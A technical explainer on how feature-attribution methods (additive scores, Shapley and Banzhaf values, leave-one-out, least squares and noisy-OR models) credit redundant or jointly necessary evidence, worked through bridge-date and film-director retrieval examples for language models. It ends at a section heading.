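# Crediting Redundant Evidence in Model Explanations: Additive Scores and Noisy-OR Models

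## Redundant evidence, additive scores and the noisy-OR model

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for its share in producing that output. People use these numbers to question a loan decision, see which region of an image led to a label, or trace a chatbot's answer to its source documents. The numbers are easy to interpret when each part contributes something of its own, but much harder when several parts carry the same information.

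Suppose a language model receives the question "When did the bridge open?" together with four passages from a search engine. An encyclopedia entry and a newspaper article both give the year 1932, and the other two passages describe the architect and the tolls. The model answers "1932". The encyclopedia and the newspaper could each get full credit for the answer, since either would have been enough. They could also get half each, or they could get none, since the model would have given the same answer if only one of them had been missing. Such overlap is common. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents collected for one query tend to share content, and calls the assumption that they are independent unrealistic.

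### Units, subsets and scores

A unit is one removable piece of the input. In *ContextCite* (2024), by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, the units are mostly sentences of the text that a language model reads before answering. For an image, they may be patches of similar pixels. The choice of units matters for redundancy. If the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper article formed one unit, there would be no need to divide credit between them.

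A set function assigns a number to every subset of the units. Here v(S) is the model's probability of answering "1932" when only the passages in S are present. If v is 0.10 with no passages and 0.95 with all four, the passages together raised the probability by 0.85. We can remove a unit by deleting it, blanking it out or replacing it with a typical value, and each choice gives a different v. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this as often the most consequential choice in attributions based on the Shapley value, defined below.

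An additive attribution gives each unit one score and predicts the effect of a subset by summing. Lundberg and Lee, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), define the class by the formula

g(S) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the units i in S,

where φ₀ is the predicted output with no units present. With φ₀ = 0.10 and scores of 0.40 and 0.30 for two passages, the prediction for both together is 0.80. The score of a passage stays the same whatever else is in the context.

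The leave-one-out score of a unit is the drop in v when only that unit is removed. A different question might ask where the director of a certain film was born, with one passage naming the director and another giving the director's birthplace. If the model answers with probability 1 when it has both passages and 0 otherwise, each passage has a leave-one-out score of 1. The two scores sum to 2, which is twice the drop from removing both passages.

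The Shapley value repairs the sum. It adds the units one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over the subsets S without i,

where n is the number of units. In the film example the passage that arrives second always adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. Sarpong and Commey do the same sum for the function x₁·x₂. They also restate the result that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953: no other rule meets four conditions at once. The scores must sum to the total effect, interchangeable units must score equally, a unit that never changes anything must score zero, and the scores for a sum of set functions must be the sums of the separate scores. Exact computation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets, which is generally out of reach beyond about 20 units.

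A Shapley value is still an additive attribution. Scores of ½ and ½ add up to the correct total for both passages, but they predict ½ for the director passage alone, where the model gives 0. The scores also depend on the starting point. If the director passage is treated as already present, the birthplace passage gets all the credit.

A set function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a unit never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. The newspaper article might raise the probability of "1932" by 0.60 in an empty context and by 0.05 once the encyclopedia entry is there, which fits the definition. The film example violates it, because the birthplace passage adds 0 by itself and 1 alongside other evidence.

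An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts how the model's output changes when its inputs change. If it predicts 0.80 for a subset of the inputs and the model gives 0.95, its error on that subset is 0.15. To test faithfulness, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove the highest-scoring sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the response falls. They also draw random subsets of sentences, sum the scores in each, and compute the rank correlation between those sums and the model's actual probabilities.

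### Three additive methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the earliest of the three best-known additive methods. LIME switches off random groups of units and queries the model on each altered input. It then fits a linear model with few nonzero coefficients to the probabilities, giving more weight to inputs close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

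KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced a year later, uses the same regression with different weights. A subset of k out of n units gets the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) counts the subsets of that size. With these weights, a regression over all subsets returns the Shapley values exactly.

ContextCite applied the approach to language models. It deletes random subsets of sentences from the context, records the probability of the original response, converts it to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and fits a sparse linear model to the result. In one example with Llama-3-8B, 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same log-odds target and sparse regression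 for its surrogate models.

Additive scores can describe a language model well. Across three datasets of question answering and summarization, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their scores accurately ranked the effects of random deletions. But they averaged these results over response sentences, without separating statements with redundant support from those with a single source.

### Four relations between units

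Two units can be related by the source of their information or by their effects on the output, and these two relations are easy to confuse.

Copies repeat information from the same origin. If the newspaper took the year 1932 from the encyclopedia, it would repeat the encyclopedia's mistake if that year were wrong. Corroboration is support from units whose errors are independent, as when the reporter looked up the date in the town archive instead. The newspaper article could be word for word the same in both cases, so readers can distinguish a copy from a corroborating source only if they know where the information came from.

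*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013), by Max Henrion, describes a case that shows how easily people overlook shared origins. (Henrion wrote the paper in the late 1980s, and it went online in 2013. The other noisy-OR papers dated 2013 are also older texts.) Henrion was building a belief network, a graph of causes and effects with probabilities attached, for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. The plant pathologist who supplied the judgments at first treated cold stress in the orchard and reports of cold stress in the region as separate consequences of the recorded winter weather. On reflection, he found that the two were still linked once the weather was known. The graph lacked a variable for whether there had actually been cold stress in the region. Once that variable was added, he accepted the two as independent given its value. Two newspaper articles that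 rely on the same press release are similarly linked.

Units are substitutes if any one of them is enough for the output, and jointly necessary if all of them are needed, like the two passages about the film director. These relations depend on the model. Copies of a passage are substitutes if the model needs to read the fact only once, but not if its confidence rises with each repetition. Passages can also be substitutes without being copies. For example, one might give the year the bridge opened and another its age on a stated date.

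A simple way to check how two units A and B interact is to compute v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅). The result is zero when their effects add, negative when their effects overlap, and positive when their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The film passages give +1, and two passages that are each certain to suffice alone give −1. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) applies a related measure, with the sign reversed, to place document-search systems on a scale from redundancy to synergy. The sign does not distinguish copies from corroboration, because both can overlap in their effect on the output.

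Cohen-Wang and colleagues use "corroborative" in another sense, for attribution that finds sources that support a statement, whether or not the model relied on them. They call attribution "contributive" if it finds sources that caused the model to produce the statement.

### Noisy-OR

Noisy-OR is a rule for combining several causes of one yes-or-no effect. Suppose that cause i, when present, succeeds in producing the effect with probability pᵢ. It then fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails. If the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of the separate failure probabilities, so

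P(effect | S) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ), multiplied over the causes i in S.

Under noisy-OR, two causes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 produce the effect with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The second cause adds only 0.2, though it would add 0.5 alone, because it makes a difference only when the first fails. Noisy-OR is submodular for the same reason. The gain from a new cause is its own pᵢ times the probability that all the causes already present fail, and that probability never rises as more causes are added.

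Henrion credits the model to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, citing a 1986 paper. *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013) starts from Pearl's 1988 version and attributes a cause's failure to an inhibitor with its own probability. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) cites earlier work for the idea by Good (1961), Suppes (1970), Habbema (1976), and Kim and Pearl (1983).

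The formula assumes that each cause can produce the effect alone, and that its chance of doing so does not depend on which other causes are present or on whether they fail. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) explains that, in medicine, the second assumption means that whether one disease fails to produce a symptom is independent of whether another disease fails to. Copies violate the second assumption because they fail together, so noisy-OR over-counts them.

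Effects also occur when none of the listed causes is present. The probability of that is the leak, which *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (2013) treats as one more cause standing for everything the model leaves out. With a leak of λ the formula becomes

P(effect | S) = 1 − (1 − λ) ∏ (1 − pᵢ).

In Henrion's apple-tree network, late-season growth makes a tree more vulnerable to cold. Late pruning, late fertilization or a warm autumn can cause this growth, which has a probability of 0.1 when all three are absent. The expert estimated the probability at 0.6 with a warm autumn alone and 0.8 with late pruning alone. With late fertilization alone, it is about 0.8, the value that reproduces the other figures.

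These estimates already include the base rate, because other causes can act even when late pruning is the only listed cause present. Putting 0.6 and 0.8 directly into the formula along with the leak would count the base rate three times and give 0.93 for a warm autumn with late pruning. Henrion therefore divides each failure probability by 0.9. This gives 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44 for the warm autumn and 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 for the pruning, so the combined probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.22 = 0.91. The expert had estimated 0.9 when asked directly. With all three causes, the formula gives 0.98.

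Noisy-OR was attractive in practice because it needs fewer numbers. A full table for n causes needs 2ⁿ, while noisy-OR needs n plus one for the leak, so the apple-tree case took four judgments instead of eight. The fit was looser for another symptom, the loss of fine root hairs, where an extended version of the rule used 5 numbers instead of 18 and differed from the expert's figures by up to 0.15. These comparisons test the formula against one man's estimates, not against records of actual trees.

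To apply noisy-OR to the bridge question, let pᵢ be the chance that passage i alone leads the model to answer "1932", and let the leak be the chance that the model gives the year from memory. A language model does not make an independent random draw for each passage, so noisy-OR is a guess about the shape of v here, and we can test it only by removing passages from the context.

### "Additive" needs a scale

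Noisy-OR looks like the opposite of an additive rule, but taking logarithms of the failure probability gives

log(1 − P) = log(1 − λ) + Σ log(1 − pᵢ).

Each cause contributes a fixed amount, whatever else is present. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) writes each failure probability as exp(−θ), where θ is that amount, so combining causes means adding their θ values. In the apple-tree example, θ is 0.11 for the leak, 0.81 for the warm autumn and 1.50 for late pruning. These add up to 2.42, so the chance of no late growth is exp(−2.42) ≈ 0.09.

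Agosta (2013), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions*, describes the same two properties of the rule. The probability that the effect is absent splits into one factor per cause. The pairwise check from above, which Agosta calls additive synergy, is negative for the probability that the effect is present. Its value works out to −(1 − λ)p₁p₂, so the overlap grows with the strength of each cause.

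Other scales give different predictions. The table shows the predicted probability of late growth after both a warm autumn and late pruning, calculated from the base rate of 0.1 and the two single-cause estimates of 0.6 and 0.8.

| Scale on which the two effects add | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Probability | 1.30 (impossible) |
| Log-odds, as in ContextCite | 0.98 |
| Log of the failure probability (noisy-OR) | 0.91 |
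| Expert's direct estimate | 0.90 |

"No interaction" therefore means something different on each scale, so *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines it separately for differences in probability, for log-probabilities and for log-odds. Using log-odds also makes an explanation harder to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that log-odds are a more natural target for a linear explanation, which can output any real number, but that its coefficients then no longer correspond to changes in the predicted probability.

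When two passages are exact substitutes, no change of scale makes their scores additive. Suppose the model's probability is 0.10 with neither passage and 0.95 with the encyclopedia entry, the newspaper article, or both. The article adds nothing after the entry but a great deal without it. This remains true under any transformation that preserves the order of the probabilities, so no fixed score for the article fits both cases. Noisy-OR also fails to fit these probabilities, because it predicts that the second passage will raise the probability slightly closer to 1, while the model's probability stays at 0.95.

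### Several facts at once

An answer usually depends on more than one fact. A coverage model gives each fact k a weight wₖ and credits a subset for the facts it covers. With one noisy-OR per fact it reads

F(S) = Σ wₖ [1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢₖ)],

where the sum runs over facts, the product runs over the units in S, and pᵢₖ is the chance that unit i establishes fact k. Say that an answer gives the bridge's opening year, with weight 0.6, and its architect, with weight 0.4, and that any passage stating a fact establishes it with probability 0.9. The encyclopedia entry, which states only the year, earns 0.54. A second passage with the year adds 0.054, and a passage with the architect adds 0.36.

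If every pᵢₖ is 0 or 1, a fact is either covered or not. Ribeiro and colleagues used a function of this form in 2016 for the related problem of choosing a small set of explanations to show a user without repeating features. *MaxShapley* (2025) replaces the noisy-OR with a maximum, so only the best support for each point counts.

All these versions are submodular when the weights are positive, so none of them can represent jointly necessary units. In the film example, each passage alone gives 0, so noisy-OR has to set both probabilities to 0 and then predicts 0 for the pair as well. One solution is to treat the two passages as a single unit, but this requires knowing beforehand that they belong together.

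### How evidence should count, and how a model counts it

Noisy-OR can answer two different questions. The first is how much a second report of a fact should raise anyone's confidence in it, which depends on where the reports came from and how reliable they are. The other is how much the second report raised the probability that a particular model assigned to its answer. A faithful explanation answers the question about the model, even when the model weighs evidence badly.

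Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made a similar distinction for Shapley values. They compared two ways of filling in absent features when features are correlated. The interventional way breaks the correlation between present and absent features. The observational way keeps it, so a feature can get credit for the information it carries about others. In one test, they trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without body mass index as an input. The observational values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

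Chen and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the purpose, with interventional values better suited to explaining a bank's model and observational values to searching for genes. In a model of loan defaults, changing the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the predicted risk much faster than changing those that the observational values ranked highest. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes drove the response to a drug, the observational values for a sparse linear model identified more of those 40 genes than the interventional values did.

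An explanation can be faithful to a model that misjudges whether evidence is redundant. Suppose a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.60 after one newspaper article and 0.84 after a second one copied from the same press release. Noisy-OR with no leak and p = 0.6 for each article fits these figures exactly, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. It describes the model faithfully but overstates the evidence, because the second article gave no new reason to believe the date. A model that stayed at 0.60 after an independent report from the town archive would make the opposite mistake, and a faithful explanation would have to give that report no credit for raising the probability.

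## One fact stated in two passages: the credit rules worked by hand

This example returns to the bridge question, with only the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper article in the context. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that the model never knows the opening year from memory and always gives it after reading either passage. The probability of "1932" is then 0 with neither passage and 1 with the encyclopedia entry, the newspaper article or both. The passages are substitutes, and swapping them changes none of the four probabilities, so any even-handed rule must give them equal scores. The common rules differ in how large they make those scores.

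### Four ways to score the pair

The most direct way to score a passage is to add it to an empty context and record the change in probability. Each passage raises the probability from 0 to 1, so each scores 1. The scores sum to 2, more than any probability can rise, because they count the same fact twice.

Leave-one-out scoring starts from the full context instead. Deleting either the newspaper article or the encyclopedia entry changes nothing while the other is still there, so both passages score 0, although together they account for the whole answer. *MaxShapley* lists the same two defects of leave-one-out scores, which give redundant sources too little credit and need not sum to the total.

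The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the passages can be added. Whichever passage comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets ½. The scores sum to 1, which is correct for the pair. But when the context contains only the newspaper article, its score predicts a probability of ½, while the model's probability is 1.

A fourth approach fits an additive formula to all four values by least squares. The slope for the newspaper article is the average output with the article minus the average output without it. The outputs are 1 and 1 with the article and 0 and 1 without it, so the slope is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The slope for the encyclopedia entry is the same. The four outputs average 0.75 and the subsets average one passage each, so the intercept is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

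This formula predicts 0.25 for an empty context, 0.75 for either passage alone and 1.25 for both. Every prediction is off by 0.25, so the squared errors sum to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The squared deviations of the outputs from their average sum to 0.75. The formula therefore explains 1 − 0.25/0.75, or two thirds, of the variance.

| | Score of each passage | Prediction for neither | Prediction for one | Prediction for both |
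|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, subtracted from the full output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Least squares | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The model itself | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the errors over the four subsets add up to 1, counting the one-passage case twice. No additive formula can have a smaller total error. Its predictions always satisfy g(both) − g(first) − g(second) + g(neither) = 0, while the model's values give 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the sizes of the four errors must total at least 1. The choice of rule only affects where the error falls. Scores measured alone put all of it on the full context, and leave-one-out scores put all of it on the empty one. The Shapley value divides it between the two single passages, and least squares spreads it evenly over all four subsets.

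So additive attribution over-counts redundant evidence with some scores but not others. Scoring each passage alone gives the pair twice its actual effect, and the least-squares formula overstates the effect by a quarter. Leave-one-out scores under-count it. Shapley values add up to the correct total but predict too small an effect for a single passage on its own.

### What else is in the context

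The scores differ because the rules differ in how often the other passage is present when a passage's contribution is measured. Suppose the encyclopedia entry is present with probability t. The newspaper article adds 1 if the entry is missing and 0 otherwise, so its expected contribution is 1 − t. This equals the article's score measured alone when t = 0 and its leave-one-out score when t = 1.

The least-squares slope is the same quantity at t = ½. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, prove more generally that if random subsets include each unit independently with probability t, and each subset is weighted by its probability, then a unit's slope in the best-fitting additive formula is its expected contribution at that t. When t is ½, all subsets count equally and the slope is called the Banzhaf value, which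 Sarpong and Commey list as an alternative to the Shapley value.

Guillermo Owen proved that the Shapley value is the expected contribution averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, a result that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. For two substitutes, the expected contribution is 1 − t, which averages ½, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal.

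The Shapley value and the least-squares slope differ once a third passage gives the year. A passage now adds something only if both others are missing, which has probability (1 − t)² when each is included with probability t. Averaging this over t from 0 to 1 gives a Shapley value of ⅓, so the three scores still sum to 1. The least-squares slope falls to ¼ and the intercept rises to 0.5, so the linear formula predicts a 50% chance of "1932" in an empty context, where the model never answers correctly. The formula explains 3/7 of the variance, or 43%. For n passages the share is n/(2ⁿ − 1), which is 27% for four.

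The deletion rate therefore affects additive scores fitted by deleting passages at random. If each of the two passages stays in the context with probability 0.9, the fitted slope is 0.1 for each passage and the intercept is 0.81. The model predicts 1.01 with both passages and 0.91 with one, close to the true value of 1, but it predicts 0.81 with neither, where the true value is 0. The same newspaper article scores 0.5 when the procedure deletes half the passages and 0.1 when it deletes a tenth of them.

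Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found additive scores dividing credit this way on real documents. For questions about long PDF files, they looked for every place that states a fact needed for the answer. The answer to one question, a survey figure of 92 percent, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. Benchmarks usually list only one such place as the correct evidence.

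Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on contexts of this kind with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, using 128 random deletions for each context. When the fact had a copy elsewhere in the context, the listed evidence scored about a third as much as when the fact appeared only once. All the copies together scored about as much as a single unrepeated passage. The average rank of the listed evidence among the blocks of text fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so someone who checked only the top five blocks would often have missed it. The rankings for individual documents were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 deletions, so Yuan and colleagues report averages.

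### Adding a correction for each pair

An obvious repair is to add a term for the overlap. Let x₁ be 1 if the encyclopedia entry is present and 0 if it is not, and define x₂ in the same way for the newspaper article. The formula

x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

matches all four values. The coefficient of −1 is the result of the pairwise check from the previous section.

The pairwise repair fails when there are three copies. The three passages contribute 1 each and the three pairs subtract 1 each, so the formula predicts 0 even though the context states the year three times. With four copies, it predicts 4 − 6 = −2. An exact formula for three copies also needs a term of +1 for the triple. For n copies, it needs a term for every group, with signs that alternate by group size.

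We could instead refit the formula to all eight subsets of the three passages. Marichal and Mathonet's expression for the best-fitting polynomial of limited order gives an intercept of ⅛, adds ¾ for each passage and subtracts ½ for each pair. The prediction for three copies rises from 0 to 0.875, a large improvement, and the prediction for every subset is off by exactly ⅛. However, the predicted probability still falls from 1.125 with two copies to 0.875 with three.

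But refitting changes the meaning of the pairwise term. The overlap between the encyclopedia entry and the newspaper article was −1 when they were the only two sources, and it is −½ now, although neither text has changed. Averaging over t instead of fixing it at ½ does not prevent this. *Faith-Shap* (2022) gives the formula for the Shapley interaction index, which averages the pairwise check along the same path as the Shapley value. For two passages among n copies, the index is −1/(n − 1), or −1, −½ and −⅓ for two, three and four copies. A small negative interaction between two passages may mean that they have little in common, or that a third passage usually makes both unnecessary.

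### Passages that succeed only some of the time

So far, one passage has always been enough to produce the answer. Now suppose that a single passage leads the model to answer "1932" with probability 0.6. The table shows what different rules predict as we add more such passages.

| Rule | One passage | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.936 |
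| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each rule corresponds to an assumption about when the passages succeed. Adding the probabilities is correct if no two passages ever succeed on the same occasion, which is possible for two passages at 0.3 each but not at 0.6. Noisy-OR is correct if the successes are independent. Taking the maximum is correct if the weaker passage succeeds only when the stronger one does, which for equally strong passages means that they succeed on exactly the same occasions. For two passages at 0.6 each, the probability that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, depending on how often both succeed.

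The maximum rule is correct for exact copies. If the encyclopedia is right 60% of the time, the chance of a correct date stays at 0.6 however many newspapers reprint its date. Noisy-OR wrongly raises that chance to 0.84 for two copies and 0.9999 for ten. For ten independent reports, each right 60% of the time, noisy-OR's 0.9999 would be correct and the maximum rule's 0.6 would be far too low.

*MaxShapley* uses the maximum as a conservative default. It allows for an extra reward when several sources support a point, but warns that many retrieved passages may be copies or minor rewrites of the same evidence. A reader who doesn't know whether the newspaper article is a copy or an independent report can average over the two cases. If they are equally likely, the chance that at least one of the two sources has the right date is halfway between 0.6 and 0.84, or 0.72.

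The two rules agree in the example that opened this section, where one passage always suffices. Noisy-OR gives 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 for the pair, and the maximum is also 1. An experiment can therefore show which rule the model follows only if it uses passages that each leave the model less than fully confident, so that a second passage could raise its confidence.

Weaker passages also make the pairwise correction more useful. Multiplying out the noisy-OR for three passages at 0.6 gives

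1.8 − 3 × 0.36 + 0.216 = 0.936,

so a formula that stops at pairs predicts 0.72, well short of the true value. For three passages at 0.1 it predicts 0.270, against 0.271. Pairwise terms are adequate as long as the evidence is weak and there is not much of it.

### The Shapley value of a noisy-OR unit

For a noisy-OR, the general Shapley formula reduces to a single integral, which follows from Owen's theorem in a few steps.

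Suppose each passage arrives at a time drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. All arrival orders are then equally likely, as the Shapley value requires. If passage i arrives at time t, each other passage has already arrived with probability t, independently of the rest.

On arrival, passage i adds pᵢ times the probability that all the passages already present have failed. If passage j has arrived, it contributes a factor of 1 − pⱼ to that probability. If it has not arrived, its factor is 1. The expected factor is t(1 − pⱼ) + (1 − t) = 1 − t·pⱼ. Because the arrivals are independent, the expected product is the product of these expected factors. Averaging over the arrival time of passage i gives

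φᵢ = pᵢ ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t·pⱼ) dt, with the product over all j other than i.

For two passages at 0.6, each gets 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42, and the scores sum to 0.84. For three, the integral of (1 − 0.6t)² from t = 0 to t = 1 is 1 − 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.52, so each gets 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, and the scores sum to 0.936. Both totals match the table. The scores always sum to the noisy-OR value because the integrands, summed over all i, are the derivative of 1 − ∏(1 − t·pⱼ), which rises from 0 at t = 0 to the full noisy-OR value at t = 1. When every p is 1, each of n substitutes gets 1/n.

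A leak multiplies every score by 1 − λ, because the listed causes can make a difference only when the leak has not already produced the effect. In Henrion's apple-tree network, the leak was 0.1, and the success probabilities were 0.56 for a warm autumn and 0.78 for late pruning. The Shapley values, 0.31 for the autumn and 0.51 for the pruning, together account for the rise in the probability of late growth from 0.10 to 0.91.

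When the strengths differ, the division depends on the rule. Suppose the encyclopedia entry succeeds with probability 0.6 and the newspaper article with probability 0.5. Under noisy-OR, the entry gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the article gets 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, for a total of 0.8. Under the maximum rule, the total is 0.6. The two passages split the 0.5 that either could supply, and the entry alone gets the remaining 0.1, so the scores are 0.35 and 0.25. The entry leads by 0.1 under both rules, but the article's share of the total is slightly larger under noisy-OR. The fast algorithm in *MaxShapley* is based on the same kind of division as the maximum rule here, with more sources.

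*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (Wei and Wei, 2025) applies the integral to a network of devices that take part independently. The integrand is a polynomial in t, so all n scores can be computed exactly with a number of operations that grows as n², without going through the 2ⁿ subsets. In the paper's test with 100 devices, an approximate version needed about 18,000 operations and was accurate to within 0.0000004. Averaging over 100,000 random orders took about 40 million operations and left an error of 0.0008.

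The speed depends on the noisy-OR describing the output correctly. If it does, the probabilities pᵢ are also more informative than the Shapley values calculated from them. For three passages with p = 0.6, the probabilities give the correct output for every subset, while the Shapley values of 0.312 give it only for the full and empty sets. For a single passage, they predict 0.312 instead of 0.6. Adding the third passage also lowers each Shapley value from 0.42 to 0.312 but leaves each p unchanged.

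### Removing passages instead of adding them

Many explanation methods work by deletion. They start from the full context N, remove a set of passages R, and record the drop in the output,

g(R) = f(N) − f(N∖R),

where f is the output with the passages that remain. The drop g contains the same information as f, but its shape can be the opposite.

When two passages are substitutes, removing either one has no effect, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. The joint drop of 1 is therefore larger than the sum of the separate drops, which is 0. In the film question from the previous section, both passages are necessary, so the separate drops sum to 2 while the joint drop is 1. The effect saturates when we add substitutes or remove jointly necessary passages, because the first passage added or removed has the full effect.

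| | Substitutes | Jointly necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Add one | 1 | 0 |
| Add both | 1 | 1 |
| Remove one | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 1 | 1 |

The same reversal occurs in activation patching, a method for studying the inside of neural networks. Researchers run a network on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then copy the activity of one component from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a component C that becomes active if either A or B is active. Copying corrupted activity for either one alone into the clean run has no effect, because the other is still intact. Copying clean activity for either one into the corrupted run restores the output. If C needs both A and B, the results are reversed. A researcher who runs only one of the two experiments will overlook A and B in one of these circuits.

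Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, states the general rule in game theory terms, where g is the "dual" of f. If f has diminishing returns, g has increasing returns, and vice versa. To see why, suppose we have already removed R and now remove passage i. The extra drop in f equals what i would add to the passages that are left. As R grows, fewer passages are left, and with diminishing returns i adds at least as much to a smaller set, so removing i later lowers f by at least as much as removing it earlier.

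The effects of separate groups, measured from an empty context, can always sum to at least their joint effect even when f does not have diminishing returns. Pintér gives an example, which in probabilities could be a model that reaches 0.4 with any one or two of three passages and 0.7 with all three. No combination has a larger effect than the sum of its parts. Removing one or two passages lowers the probability by 0.3, but removing all three lowers it by 0.7. f does not have diminishing returns here because the second passage adds nothing and the third adds 0.3.

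Wei and Wei note that Shapley values stay the same whether we add passages or remove them. Reversing an order of arrival gives an order of removal in which each passage has the same effect at its turn. But switching from adding to removing turns a passage's score measured alone into its leave-one-out score, and vice versa.

Yuan and colleagues measured both kinds of removal on real documents. They gave four models six pages at a time, always including a page with a copy of the needed fact, and covered text with gray boxes or, for the text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder. When they masked only the evidence listed in the benchmark, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they masked every place they had found the fact. 41% to 56% of individual answers stayed correct under the first mask but not the second. Masking random lines covering the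 same area changed 4% to 10% of the answers.

The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correctly answered questions per model, and Yuan and colleagues selected cases that had copies. Some answers probably survived the second mask because the figure was still visible in an image. That would make the measured gap too small.

Such gaps matter in practice because some systems rely on single removals. EVICT, for example, has a model mask the region it cites and withhold its answer if nothing changes. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, cited the listed evidence, this test would reject 86% of its correct answers whose fact appeared more than once, compared with 16% where the fact appeared in one place. Masking every copy avoids this mistake but does not reveal which copy the model read, because two places that state the same fact produce the same results under every combination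 of masks.

### Noisy-OR over removed units

Since noisy-OR levels off, it may look suitable for redundant evidence whichever way we run the experiment. But applied to removals it has the wrong shape for substitutes. Let aᵢ be the drop from removing passage i alone, and predict the drop from removing a set R as

h(R) = 1 − ∏ (1 − aᵢ), multiplied over the passages in R.

This prediction cannot exceed the sum of the separate drops. The proof adds one passage at a time. Write P for the product so far and s for the sum of the drops so far. With one passage, P = 1 − s. Suppose P ≥ 1 − s for some set, and add a passage with drop a. The new product is P − aP. Since P is at most 1, this is at least P − a, which is at least 1 − (s + a). So the inequality holds for the larger set, and the prediction h = 1 − P is at most the sum of the drops.

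The same bound holds for a coverage model with several noisy-ORs, as long as their weights are not negative, because each term obeys it separately. h can fit jointly necessary passages. With a = 1 for each passage, h is 1 whether one or both are removed. For substitutes, removing either passage alone causes no drop, so h predicts no drop from removing both, but the model then loses its answer completely.

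We can also fit the a's to all the removals of the two substitutes instead of taking them from single removals. Least squares gives a = 0.32 for each passage, which predicts 0.53 for the pair and leaves a squared error of 0.42. A plain additive formula with no intercept gives ⅓ for each passage and ⅔ for the pair, with a smaller squared error of 0.33. Noisy-OR fits worse because it predicts that removing both passages has a smaller effect than the two single removals added together, when for substitutes the effect is larger.

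This happens even if the model exactly follows a noisy-OR as passages are added. For example, three passages with p = 0.6 each give a full output of 0.936.

| Passages removed | Actual drop | Sum of the single drops | Noisy-OR of the single drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Two | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.183 |
| Three | 0.936 | 0.288 | 0.261 |

Each single drop is small because the other two passages remain. Under either rule, these drops are not enough to determine how much the model loses once the last passage is gone, and noisy-OR does slightly worse than addition. *Knowledge Dependency Estimation for Reliable Question Answering* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless applies noisy-OR to removed units in its estimator, Knot, and then rescales the result. The bound need not hold after rescaling.

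Some questions combine both relations. Suppose two passages name the director of the film, two others give the director's birthplace, and the model needs one passage of each kind. Adding any single passage to an empty context has no effect, so a noisy-OR over added passages predicts 0 for all four together. Removing any single passage from the full context also has no effect, so a noisy-OR over removed passages predicts no loss even when all four are removed. Each passage has a Shapley value of ¼. These values add up to the correct total but do not show which passages can replace each other.

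A rule that fits has to combine the passages for the same fact by noisy-OR and then multiply the results across facts. If each passage establishes its fact with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the model can identify the director and the birthplace with probability 0.84 each, and can answer with probability 0.71. Yuan and colleagues use the all-or-nothing version of this rule to grade search results, where a list of pages counts as a success only if it contains at least one page for every required fact. To apply it, they first had to identify which facts each question needs and which pages state them.

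## Attribution methods tested where the redundancy is known

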